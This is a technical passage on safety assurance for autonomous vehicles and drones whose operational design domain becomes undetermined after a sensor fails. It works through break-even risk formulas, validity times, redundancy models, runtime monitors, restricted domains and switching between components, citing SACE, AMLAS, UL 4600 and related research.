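h = (1 − q) h_in + q h_out

Continuing is safer than the fallback when h is below h_f. Solving for q gives the break-even probability:

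q* = (h_f − h_in) / (h_out − h_in)

Continuing is safer than the fallback if q is below q*, and less safe if q is above it. For example, if h_in is 10⁻⁶ per hour, h_out is 10⁻³ and h_f is 10⁻⁴, then q* is about 0.099, so the fallback becomes safer once the probability of being outside passes roughly 10%. Suppose the safety case also sets a target of no more than 10⁻⁵ per hour. The values in the table are illustrative.

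| Probability of being outside | Hazard rate per hour if the component stays in use | Safer than the fallback? | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | No |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | No |
| 10% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | No | No |
| 67% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | No | No |

At 5%, the risk of continuing is five times the target, and the risk of the fallback is ten times the target. If this happens during a trip, the vehicle should continue because that is less dangerous. However, its designers cannot claim that they have met their target in this situation, and they have to change the design, perhaps by adding a second sensor or a safer fallback. The premise about unsupported claims applies to what designers may plan to rely on, and it does not require anyone to choose the more dangerous option once the plan has failed.

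The component can therefore be treated as outside its ODD and still be left switched on. Hawkins and colleagues allow for a system that detects the edge of its domain but has nobody to hand over to, so that continuing autonomously is the safest option. A safety case can justify continuing by showing that every alternative is worse, but not by claiming without evidence that the component is inside its ODD.

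Under this formula, the probability of being outside the ODD does not matter in two cases. If the fallback is more dangerous than using the component outside its ODD, q* is above 1 and continuing to use the component is always safer. If the fallback is safer than using the component even inside its ODD, q* is below 0 and there was never a safety reason to use the component instead.

The formula is harder to use in practice because h_out is the rate under conditions that engineers have usually not tested. If h_out in the example is actually 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³, the break-even probability falls from about 10% to about 1%. Continuing at a 5% probability of being outside would then be about five times as dangerous as the fallback, instead of about half as dangerous as calculated earlier. An engineer who has tested a component only inside its ODD has little basis for choosing between these two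 values.

The probability q is often uncertain too. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a monitor that uses data such as position, speed and acceleration to forecast the probability that a car will leave its ODD within the next few time steps. The monitor issues a standard warning when the probability passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. The break-even probability could help designers choose such thresholds. But the decision depends most on such a forecast after a sensor loss, when the forecast has to start from an increasingly old reading and so becomes less informative.

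If nobody can estimate q, the sizes of the two possible errors still give some guidance. With the original illustrative rates, continuing while outside adds 9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour compared with the fallback, while falling back while inside adds about 10⁻⁴ per hour compared with continuing. The first error adds about nine times as much, which favours the fallback unless there is good reason to believe that the component is inside.

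Comparing hourly rates can mislead when the options take different lengths of time. Suppose the fallback stops a car within five minutes, while continuing means another hour of driving. If the probability of being outside the domain is 5%, the fallback has the higher hourly rate, but its total risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the hour of driving. The fallback is then the better choice, provided the car is safe once it has stopped.

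If the target applies to the average over a vehicle's whole life, as a manufacturer might argue, a car can meet it while exposing people to much greater danger in some hours. Suppose that the sensor is unavailable for 1% of operating hours and that the car carries on, even though the probability of being outside its domain is 67% in those hours. With the illustrative rates, the overall average is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets the target, but the people in the car during those hours face nearly seven times the hourly danger of a fallback that was available to them. Reporting only the average would conceal the engineers' choice to let the car carry on. Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk of an autonomous car, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable, so they want engineers to document and communicate the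 basis of that judgement.

### What safety-case guidance covers

The SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, comes close to the strict rule. It divides the claim that an autonomous system is safe into two claims, one for operation inside the defined domain and one for operation outside it. To support the second claim, a developer has to show that the system recognises when it is leaving the domain, follows a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable, and remains safe during the transitions.

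SACE also describes two measures that resolve doubt about the edge of the domain in favour of "outside". Sensor data may be noisy, late or infrequent, and sensors may drift with age, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend making the limits used in operation tighter than the real ones. In one example, a drone can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its on-board limit is a wind speed of 12 km/h. If a system keeps switching between "inside" and "outside", they suggest it may be better to count it as outside for a minimum period.

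SACE covers leaving the domain and failing to recognise its edge, but its model of transitions has only four states. A system is either inside or outside the domain, and it either operates autonomously or does not. None of these states describes a system whose position relative to the domain nobody can determine. The nearest example in SACE is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and cannot tell when sleet has turned into snow. The robot's difficulty is that the boundary is vague, whereas a failed sensor can make even a precise boundary impossible to check.

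A developer can still fit a lost sensor into the SACE argument. It requires developers to identify every potentially hazardous failure to recognise the boundary and to provide sufficient mitigation for each. Losing the data for a constraint is plainly such a failure. The four-state model then helps to set out the possible mistakes:

| Decision when the domain is undetermined | If the system is really inside | If the system is really outside |
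|---|---|---|
| Continue autonomously | Normal operation | Autonomous operation outside the domain, with increased risk |
| End autonomous operation | An unnecessary handover, safe if it succeeds in time | A necessary handover, safe if it succeeds in time |

Engineers could easily overlook the lower row's condition that the fallback must also be safe inside the domain. A system that treats "unknown" as "outside" will sometimes start its fallback there, in ordinary conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that can navigate by itself only where a channel is wide enough. The crew expect a handover in a narrow channel, but they may not be ready to take control in a wide one.

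For learned components, Hawkins and colleagues refer developers to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), a companion method from York. Developers who follow AMLAS record the assumptions behind a component, monitor them during operation and plan what to do if one proves false. For example, a car with a pedestrian detector meant for daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. If the light sensor fails at noon, the assumption of daylight is still true, but the car can no longer check it. The deployment stage of AMLAS covers false assumptions but has no separate step for assumptions that cannot be checked.

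The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* contains a more direct version of the rule, though a survey does not have the force of a standard. Under what it calls "runtime admission", a system may use a capability only after checks on its own health, the environment, the available fallback and the evidence that supports the intended use. The system may have to refuse a capability after a safety-relevant sensor has failed, and it must keep checking the conditions after the capability has started. The survey also requires developers to specify how a monitor behaves when the monitor itself fails. They would then have to choose between the strict and lenient rules in advance, so the choice would not depend on how a programmer happened to write a comparison.

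UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Its publisher, ULSE, says it helps developers answer questions such as what happens if a sensor is covered in mud, and whether vehicles can identify hazardous weather and adjust. If mud covers the sensor that should have detected the weather, the domain becomes undetermined. The scope of the 2023 edition includes physical damage to sensors and describes the standard's lists of points to consider as non-exhaustive, so design teams have to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and ODD. A developer whose safety case ignores missing domain data therefore cannot defend the omission merely by showing that no list mentions it.

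Among the international standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through glare. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls these two standards insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, as complements. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in road vehicles.

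An undetermined domain involves both ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers the limits of working components. A broken light sensor is a fault, but the danger comes from a working pedestrian detector that may now be operating in the dark. If separate teams apply the two standards, the team analysing faults may conclude that losing the light sensor is harmless because the sensor does not control the brakes. The other team may assume that the light level is always known. Each analysis can look complete even though neither covers a pedestrian on an unlit road after the sensor has failed.

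## Establishing the domain from other evidence

The strict rule stops the air taxi from relying on its detector while the domain is undetermined, but the monitor can return "inside" again if other evidence shows that the aircraft is still between 20 and 50 m above the ground. Such evidence may exclude every height outside the band or only make those heights improbable. Shakeri points out that techniques for measuring operating conditions are largely unstandardised, so developers have to justify each substitute themselves.

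### How long the last good reading lasts

An aircraft needs time to change height, so its last good height reading limits the range of heights it could be at for a while afterwards. The *validity time* is how long after that reading engineers can still prove that the system is inside its ODD.

Let *m* be the distance from the last reading to the nearest limit, *e* the largest sensor error and *v* the highest speed at which the aircraft can approach the limit. The aircraft may have been closer to the limit than the reading indicated, but it still had at least *m* − *e* to travel, which takes at least (*m* − *e*)/*v*. If the monitor needs a time *d* to detect the fault, the validity time left at that moment is

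T = (m − e)/v − d

Suppose the drone's last height reading was 35 m, which is 15 m from both limits. With an assumed maximum vertical speed of 3 m/s, a sensor error of 2 m and 0.5 s to detect the fault, the result is

T = (15 − 2)/3 − 0.5 ≈ 3.8 s

At 15 images a second, the detector can process about 57 more images in that time, enough to finish a site inspection already under way. It can't cover the rest of the descent, because going from 35 m to 20 m at 1.5 m/s takes 10 s. If the reading stops at 25 m, only 0.5 s is left. If it stops at 23 m, no time is left, because the aircraft could have crossed the lower limit before the monitor detected the fault.

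When one failure affects several constraints, the shortest validity time applies to the whole ODD. The DLR drone also needs its satellite position for the geofence. If the drone was 20 m from the boundary when it lost that position, with a position error of 3 m and a top speed of 15 m/s, the geofence's validity time is only about 0.6 s.

These figures can be wrong because height above ground changes when the ground rises, even if the aircraft flies level. Over a 10% upward slope at 10 m/s, the ground rises 1 m every second, which cuts the 3.8 s to about 2.8 s. If the aircraft crosses the edge of a roof 15 m high, its height above the surface below drops from 35 m to 20 m at once. A limit on the aircraft's speed doesn't account for that drop, so over a city the calculation needs an allowance for the tallest building within reach.

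The limit of 3 m/s may hold in normal flight but fail in a strong downdraught or after a motor breaks. The failure may take longer to detect than assumed if the sensor keeps repeating 35 m instead of sending no reading. Whatever caused the failure may also have changed the conditions, as in the earlier example of snow.

Some conditions can change so quickly that a past reading has no useful validity time. A car can drive from sunlight into a dark tunnel in a fraction of a second, so a light reading taken just before the entrance can't establish the light level inside.

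### Other sensors and calculated estimates

A second sensor can support the domain claim for the rest of the flight, provided that whatever stopped the first one has not affected it too. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate this risk. It assumes that a share β of each sensor's failures has a cause that also disables the other. If each sensor fails with probability *p* during a flight, the probability of losing both is about

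βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each sensor has a probability *p* of one in a thousand of failing on a flight, and the failures have no common causes, the aircraft loses both sensors on one flight in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a common cause that disables both, it loses both on about 51 flights in a million. Beyond a certain point, reducing the causes of failure that the sensors share helps more than making each sensor more reliable.

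The DLR flights show how common causes arise. The height and geofence checks share one satellite position, all the monitor's measurements pass through one flight controller, and the drone's battery powers the whole payload. Power problems forced the team to abort the seventh flight after two minutes. The drone also carried a laser scanner, but for another project. Torens and colleagues were studying the effect of filtering on detection, and they deliberately left out the independent hardware for monitoring and machine learning that certification would require.

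Engineers can also calculate the missing height from other quantities. The table lists four possible sources for a drone that has lost its satellite position.

| Source | How it gives height | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | Air pressure falls by about 1 hPa for every 8 m of climb | Gives height above the take-off point, so uneven ground still requires a map and a position |
| Laser altimeter | Times the reflection of light from the ground | The one that DLR researchers describe is valid only up to 30 m |
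| Camera | Compares the size of a known ground marking with its size in the image | Uses the same lens as the detector |
| Accelerometers | Add up movements since the last good height | Small errors accumulate |

The barometer keeps working when satellite signals are lost, so on a short flight over a flat airfield it's a strong substitute for satellite altitude. It can't fill that role over a city, because without a horizontal position the monitor can't select the right terrain elevation to subtract.

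The camera estimate uses the relation *h* = *fW*/*w*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *W* the true width of the marking and *w* its width in the image. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a landing circle 10 m across that appears 400 pixels wide is 35 m away. The estimate does not depend on the satellites, but a fault in the lens could spoil both the height estimate and the detection.

A constant error *b* in the acceleration measured by accelerometers produces a height error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.05 m/s², the height error is 2.5 m after 10 s and 22.5 m after 30 s. For a drone hovering at 35 m, the error would reach the 13 m margin after about 23 s, assuming the estimated vertical speed was exactly right when the satellite signal failed. That is much longer than the 4.3 s calculated from the maximum speed alone, because the accelerometers show that the drone has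 hardly moved.

Two sensors may disagree without putting the domain in doubt. If one gives 30 m and the other 44 m, at least one is faulty, but both readings are within the drone's height limits. The drone is therefore within those limits as long as one reading is accurate to within 2 m. If the readings are 44 m and 56 m, the domain is undetermined until the system identifies which sensor has failed.

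Some ODD conditions are calculated even when every sensor works. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a specification language with a "determine" statement. In their example, rain counts as light when both droplet size and rain rate are below set limits. Designers could write a second rule for the same condition to use when the first lacks data, such as one based on the wiper setting in the earlier car example. But the same paper notes that an ODD may specify a cobblestone road even though a sensor might struggle to distinguish cobblestones from concrete.

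### Tracking every state that remains possible

A single indirect reading may leave many states possible, but a sequence of readings can eliminate most of them. Engineers call this *filtering*. At each step, a filter starts from the states that were possible before, adds every state the system could have reached since, and removes those that could not have produced the new reading. If a reading is missing, the filter skips the removal and the set of possible states grows. The validity time is the simplest case, in which no readings arrive.

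*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) applies filtering to an aircraft on final approach to a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. The model divides the approach into three zones and places the vehicle at the right, middle or left. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with an error that shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. The monitor is used to decide whether to land or go around.

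Suppose the vehicle is reported on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. According to the filter, four states could have produced this sequence, with the vehicle in the middle or on the left and the aircraft in either of the two nearer zones. One of them is the dangerous combination of a vehicle in the middle and an aircraft about to touch down. A monitor that used only the last report would have missed it, because that report suggests that the vehicle has finished crossing.

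The filter can also attach a probability to each state. That is straightforward if engineers know how likely every movement is, but they may have no figures for what the vehicle's driver will do. A Markov decision process represents both kinds of uncertainty. Some steps are random with known probabilities, and others are choices whose probabilities nobody knows. The monitor calculates the expected risk for every way of making the choices and keeps the highest:

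R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(π)

Here τ is the sequence of readings, π is a path the system may have taken, *r*(π) is the risk of the state where that path ends, and σ is a rule for making the unknown choices. The sum runs over all paths of the right length.

The same formula can measure doubt about whether a system is inside its ODD. If *r* is 1 for states outside the ODD and 0 for states inside, *R* is the highest probability of being outside that fits the readings. It is 0 only when every possible state is inside. If *R* is slightly above 0, designers can compare it with their safety target.

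Calculating *R* can take a lot of computation. Tracking a set of states or a single probability distribution takes little, but in a model with both kinds of uncertainty, the number of distributions to track may grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues found that discarding redundant distributions helps in practice but does not remove this worst case. They therefore developed an alternative whose running time grows only polynomially. It uses model checking, an automated search through a formal model. Their experiments showed that it was feasible, although filtering remained competitive on some problems.

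The forecasting method in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* needs only probabilities. It treats each measured ODD variable as a hidden true value plus noise and predicts how the true value will change. Without new measurements, such a forecast becomes less useful over time. For example, if the drone's height is 35 m with a standard deviation of 1 m when the readings stop, and every second adds an independent random change with a standard deviation of 2 m, the variance after *t* seconds is 1 + 4*t* m².

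| Time since last reading | Standard deviation of height | Probability of being outside 20 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 m | Less than 0.0001% |
| 6 s | 5 m | 0.3% |
| 12 s | 7 m | 3.2% |
| 20 s | 9 m | 9.6% |

The probability stays low well after the validity time has run out, because a drone rarely climbs or sinks at full speed without interruption. But this extra time depends entirely on the model's assumptions. If the random change each second has a standard deviation of 4 m instead of 2 m, the probability after 6 s is about 13%, not 0.3%. The assumed standard deviation therefore needs evidence from flights, including flights in gusty weather. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring operational domains under partial observation among the field's future research opportunities.

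### Monitors that learn to predict an exit

If engineers cannot write down a good model of the conditions, they can train a monitor on simulated operation. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer the aircraft.

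The engineers first describe the situations to simulate. In the TaxiNet example, the time ranges from 6 am to 6 pm, it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 m from the centreline, facing up to 30 degrees to either side. A flight simulator then runs these situations, and the toolkit records whether the system meets a safety requirement, such as not straying more than 2.5 m from the centreline for more than 10 time steps.

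Three further steps turn the recordings into training data:

1. The engineers keep only the quantities that a real aircraft can observe reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time of day.
2. They cut each recording into short segments, so that the monitor learns from recent events. A small patch of skid marks may cause a brief error, for example, while a long stretch may take the aircraft off the runway.
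3. They label each segment by what happens a few steps later, because the monitor has to give a warning while there is still time to switch to a safer controller.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* notes that the requirement checked in simulation may refer to events that the running system cannot observe. From the resulting labels, the monitor learns which observable patterns tend to come before a hidden problem.

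Engineers could use this procedure to prepare for the loss of a sensor by removing its data from the recordings and training a second monitor on what remains. Some of the remaining segments may be identical but have different labels, because one was followed by safe operation and the other by a violation. Torfah and colleagues include a step for resolving such ambiguities before training. If there are many, the remaining sensors do not carry enough information to tell these cases apart, and a better learning algorithm will not help.

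*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* improves the monitor by repeatedly searching for cases it gets wrong and using them to refine it, and evaluates the method in an autonomous driving case study. The value of such a monitor as evidence depends on how often it misses an exit from the ODD and how often it rejects safe operation. Suppose it misses 5% of exits and rejects 10% of safe moments, and that the component is outside its ODD in 500 of 10,000 moments. The monitor then accepts 25 of those 500 moments and 8,550 of the other 9,500. Its acceptance therefore lowers the probability that the component is outside its ODD from 5% to about 0.3%. The image monitor in the runway experiment barely lowered the corresponding probability.

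By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to situations like the simulated ones, so the learned monitor has its own operational design domain (ODD). TaxiNet's simulations end at 6 pm, so a monitor trained on them provides no evidence about taxiing at night.

Unlike EASA, the researchers use "ODD" for the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system. A learned monitor may therefore accept an aircraft at 55 m because simulated landings from there went well. Those results can be a good reason to extend the ODD, but they don't show that the aircraft is below 50 m.

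### Estimating whether the component is in scope

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software around a learned component that estimates how likely the component's current output is to be wrong. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the method. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty: model fit, input quality, and *scope compliance*, meaning whether the component is being used where its developers intended. For a traffic-sign detector, the wrapper might check whether the car's satellite position is inside the intended area.

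The wrapper can use information that the component itself never receives, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) points out. Its result for scope compliance is a probability, so it can express doubt that a monitor with only "inside" and "outside" cannot. If *p* is the probability of being out of scope and *u* the error rate within it, and designers assume that every output out of scope is wrong, the overall error rate is

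p + (1 − p)u

The DLR detector missed about 13% of its targets inside its ODD. The formula gives a miss rate of about 17% when the probability of being outside the ODD is 5%, and about 71% when that probability is 67%, as in the earlier example of a sensor blocked by snow.

If the satellite signal is lost, the wrapper cannot check the car's position, but fleet records can still help estimate the probability that the car is outside the component's domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) considers a detector for German stop signs, which would be out of scope if the car crossed into France or if Germany changed the design of its signs. The paper estimates the probability of being out of scope from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. This probability rises the longer the detector stays in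 use.

A fleet average is weak evidence about one car. If the fleet spends 0.5% of its driving time abroad, that figure may suit a car that loses its signal in central Germany, but it is far too low for one that loses its signal 2 km from the border while heading for France. Engineers need a figure for cars in the same situation, and they may have too few records to calculate one.

### Evidence from outside the vehicle

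The safety case that Gyllenhammar and colleagues call for can use evidence from sources other than on-board sensors. Whether a condition needs an on-board sensor depends largely on how quickly it can change and who controls it. Height and speed change from second to second, so the vehicle has to measure them throughout the trip. The type of road or the height of a bridge usually stays the same for months, so a planner can check it before departure.

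A clock is enough to check some conditions. Torens and Gupta give the example of an ODD that permits operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. The system can still check that condition if a light sensor fails. But the clock is a poor substitute for the sensor if the component depends on bright light, because a thunderstorm can make it dark at noon.

Before a trip, staff can inspect the lens, test each sensor and confirm that the route lies within the permitted area. These checks are strong evidence about equipment that stays the same during the trip, such as the type of camera fitted, but weaker evidence that the lens is still clean, since an insect can dirty it soon after take-off.

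Weather reports need an expiry time for the same reason. If the nearest fog is 5 km away and moves toward the vertiport at 5 m/s, it will arrive in about 17 minutes. That calculation fails if fog forms over the vertiport itself, so an operator who relies on a report also needs evidence that the air there is too dry for fog to form. A weather station at the vertiport would provide much better evidence of this than one across the city.

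Maps can support or contradict what the vehicle senses. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) develops one monitor that works without a map and another that compares the lane markings and landmarks a car detects with those on a detailed map. Both use failure rates from earlier testing and a Bayesian network, which calculates how each observation changes the probability of related events. Sun tests the map-based monitor in a driving simulator, where selected regions count as outside the ODD, and on data from real operation.

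If detected lanes match the map, that is evidence that the car's perception works and its estimated position is correct. A mismatch is harder to interpret because the camera may be faulty, the position may be wrong, or a road crew may have repainted the lanes since the survey. Using the map also requires a position, so a car that has lost its satellite signal has to recognise landmarks before it can look up anything else.

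Remote staff can supply an independent measurement. Suppose someone at the vertiport measures the drone's height with a laser rangefinder as 35 m, accurate to within 1 m, and the value takes one second to arrive. The drone may have climbed or descended up to 3 m in that time, so its height is between 31 and 39 m, safely inside the band. This evidence is valid only while new measurements keep arriving. A remote pilot who sees only the drone's own video provides less independent evidence, because dirt on the lens affects the pilot's view as well as the detector's.

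### Why the component's own confidence is not enough

Many neural networks attach a confidence score to each output, but engineers can't use this score as evidence that the network is inside its ODD. If a detector reports a person with 99% confidence, they know what that score means only from tests run inside the ODD. They would therefore need to know that the detector is inside its ODD before they could rely on the score. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet should use data such as the weather and the time of day, rather than the camera images or the network's output.

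The air taxi has a more basic problem, because an object detector scores only the objects it finds. When it finds nobody in a picture, there is no detection to score. An empty site can therefore produce the same result as a site where people are too small for the detector to recognise.

Low confidence can still serve as a warning, just as a detected person can. High confidence could support continued use only if engineers had tested the confidence estimate over a wider range of conditions than the component. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) proposes giving the uncertainty estimator its own operational design domain, wider than the model's, and checking that domain's boundaries against scenarios inside, outside and near them. In conditions that only the estimator's domain covers, testing focuses on whether the estimator detects the model's lack of knowledge.

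Suppose engineers test such an estimator at all heights up to 100 m. If the height reading stops at 35 m, the drone is 65 m below that limit, and at 3 m/s the estimator's validity time is about 20 s instead of 3.8 s. During that time, the estimator can provide evidence about the detector even if the drone has left the 20 to 50 m band. The tests would have to include pictures of people whom the detector misses and show that the estimator reports high uncertainty for those pictures.

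## Continuing in a reduced mode

When no other evidence can show whether a condition holds, engineers can sometimes change the operation so that the condition no longer matters. For instance, if an ODD requires bright light only at high speed, a vehicle whose light sensor fails can slow down.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) uses the term *fail-degraded* for a system that keeps working after a fault, with reduced performance but still in a safe state. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a car must be able to continue its trip with limitations after some faults, but only to reach a safe stop after others.

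### Shrinking the permitted domain

Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed that an automated car should carry a version of its ODD that shrinks when the car loses a capability. They call the smaller version a restricted operational domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the car's detection range. The car can then drive only where the shorter range is enough, but it may still finish its trip.

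Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how the parts work together:

1. Health monitors report the condition of the car's subsystems.
2. A manager uses these reports to determine the current restrictions on the ODD.
3. A monitor checks whether the car is operating within them.
4. A supervisor uses the result to select an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

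Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a working implementation. This shows that engineers can build the architecture, but each restriction still needs its own evidence. Nolte and colleagues also note that the 2018 paper left for future work how the driving software itself should account for the restrictions. They think a car needs both driving software that does this and a separate fallback layer, because changing the driving plan can take seconds and a critical error requires a much faster reaction.

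The restriction for a missing reading follows from the ODD. Let *x* stand for the conditions that the vehicle can still measure or control, *u* for the unknown condition, and *U* for all the values of *u* that remain possible. The restricted domain is then

R = {x : (x, u) is in the ODD for every u in U}

Inside *R*, the missing value cannot take the component outside its ODD. Evidence that rules out some values shrinks *U* and can enlarge *R*.

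In some conditions, losing a sensor has no effect on *R*. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) reports driving-simulator measurements of how far ahead a car could detect another vehicle, with a camera alone and with a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. By day the range was 204.8 m with either set-up. At night it was 193.4 m with lidar and 135.0 m without. The automated lane-keeping rules applied in the paper require at least 150 m at 130 km/h, so at that speed a car that loses its lidar still meets the requirement by day but not at night.

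Eichenseer and colleagues exclude night operation for the camera-only car. A lower speed limit might be enough instead. Assuming the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, it needs about 148 m to stop from 130 km/h and can stop within 135 m from about 123 km/h. The real limit would have to be lower, because 135 m is the greatest detection range in a simulation, and a safety case must use the distance at which the car detects nearly every obstacle.

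### A worked example with unknown friction

Suppose that a car is travelling at 100 km/h when it loses the data from which it estimates road friction. Its learned component detects obstacles reliably up to 100 m ahead, and its ODD requires the car to be able to stop within that distance. With speed *v*, delay *t*, friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration *g*, the stopping distance is

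d = vt + v²/(2μg)

Setting *d* to the detection distance *D* and solving for *v* gives the highest permitted speed:

v = μg(√(t² + 2D/(μg)) − t)

The table uses a delay of 0.5 s and assumed friction values. Real values vary with tyres, temperature and road surface.

| Road | Assumed μ | Stopping distance from 100 km/h | Highest speed for stopping within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 63 m | 129 km/h |
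| Wet | 0.5 | 93 m | 104 km/h |
| Snow | 0.3 | 145 m | 82 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 407 m | 48 km/h |

If the car cannot rule out any of these surfaces, it has to assume ice and slow to 48 km/h. At that speed it can stop in time on all four, so it no longer needs a friction estimate. If a thermometer shows that the road surface is 15 °C, the car can rule out snow and ice. The worst remaining surface is then a wet road, and the car may continue at 100 km/h, provided its designers have dealt with rarer hazards such as spilled oil.

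Koopman and colleagues, whose work Brettin and colleagues summarise, propose dividing an ODD into small parts, each with its own driving behaviour. On an icy road, for example, the car would drive more slowly and carefully. If the car cannot determine the road's friction, it could use the behaviour already designed for ice, so its developers would not have to design and test another.

However, on ice the car needs about 300 m and 15 s to slow from 100 to 48 km/h, and until then it cannot stop in time for an obstacle that appears 100 m ahead. The restricted domain is safe once the car is in it, but the safety case also has to cover the slowdown. A recent friction reading may help, though a bridge can be icy even when the road before it is dry.

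The lower speed can also create new dangers. A car doing 48 km/h on a motorway may be hit from behind by a lorry, so the restricted domain may have to exclude motorways. A car already on one would then need a safe way to leave. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* says more generally that changing the domain's scope can change which scenarios matter.

A system can adjust more than its speed. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues give the example of a car that has partly failed brakes and can either lower its top speed or keep a larger gap to other traffic. They want the car to find a suitable combination of limits in real time. If it finds none, it may have to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo trains a controller by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error,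 to keep the braking distance within the sensors' detection range. Such a controller may avoid some of the unnecessary slowing that a fixed worst-case rule causes. But it is another learned component with its own ODD, which the lost sensor may have helped to monitor, whereas a reviewer can check the formula above by hand.

For some conditions, *R* is empty. The DLR person detector has the same height limits at every permitted speed and camera angle. An aircraft with no information about its height therefore cannot make height irrelevant by changing how it flies, and needs a different detector.

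### Switching to another component

In their paper on input selection, Torens and colleagues give a method for switching between components that provide the same kind of data under different conditions. They call these *data producers*. A producer can be a sensor, such as an altimeter, or a learned component, such as a person detector. Each has its own ODD, and these may overlap.

The method relies on a *transition system*, a model that lists the states the aircraft can be in and the states that can follow each of them. A basic selection rule activates every producer that would be valid in at least one possible next state:

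sel(s) = {o : some possible successor s′ of s satisfies ODD o}

When the aircraft reaches its next state, the system passes on the output of an active producer whose ODD includes that state. To save power and computing time, an optimised rule activates the smallest set of producers whose ODDs together cover every possible next state.

In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft has a laser altimeter valid from 0 to 30 m and a satellite-based one valid from 15 to 1,000 m. The model changes height by at most 5 m per step.

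| Height now | Possible next heights | Basic rule activates | Optimised rule activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5, 10, 15 m | Both | Laser |
| 25 m | 20, 25, 30 m | Both | Laser |
| 30 m | 25, 30, 35 m | Both | Satellite |
| 35 m | 30, 35, 40 m | Both | Satellite |

The laser altimeter is still valid at 30 m but would not be if the aircraft climbed, so the optimised rule activates the satellite altimeter in advance.

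The guarantee holds only if some producer is valid in the next state. The paper's two person detectors also have speed limits, 5 m/s below 20 m and 15 m/s above it, so an aircraft that descends past 20 m at 8 m/s has no valid detector. Designers can forbid that transition, for instance by making the aircraft slow down first, or add a detector that is valid at that height and speed. Torens and colleagues' method does not cover failures for which there is no redundant producer, which they say contingency or emergency procedures typically handle.

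The method also assumes that components start and stop instantly, an assumption the team plans to relax. If a detector takes 2 s to start and the aircraft can change height at 3 m/s, the selection has to allow for a height change of at least 6 m, which is more than one step in the altimeter example.

This design helps with certification. Developers verify each detector only for its own ODD, and they can add another without retraining the existing ones. The switch is a small deterministic program, and engineers can precompute most of its decisions and store them in a table.

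All of this assumes that the system knows its current state, which is exactly what a lost sensor can take away. The state enters the method twice, once to decide which producers to activate and again to decide whose output to pass on. When only a set *K* of possible states remains, both steps need a stricter form:

- The system has to activate enough producers to cover every possible successor of every state in *K*.
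- It may pass on a single producer's output only if every state in *K* satisfies that producer's ODD.

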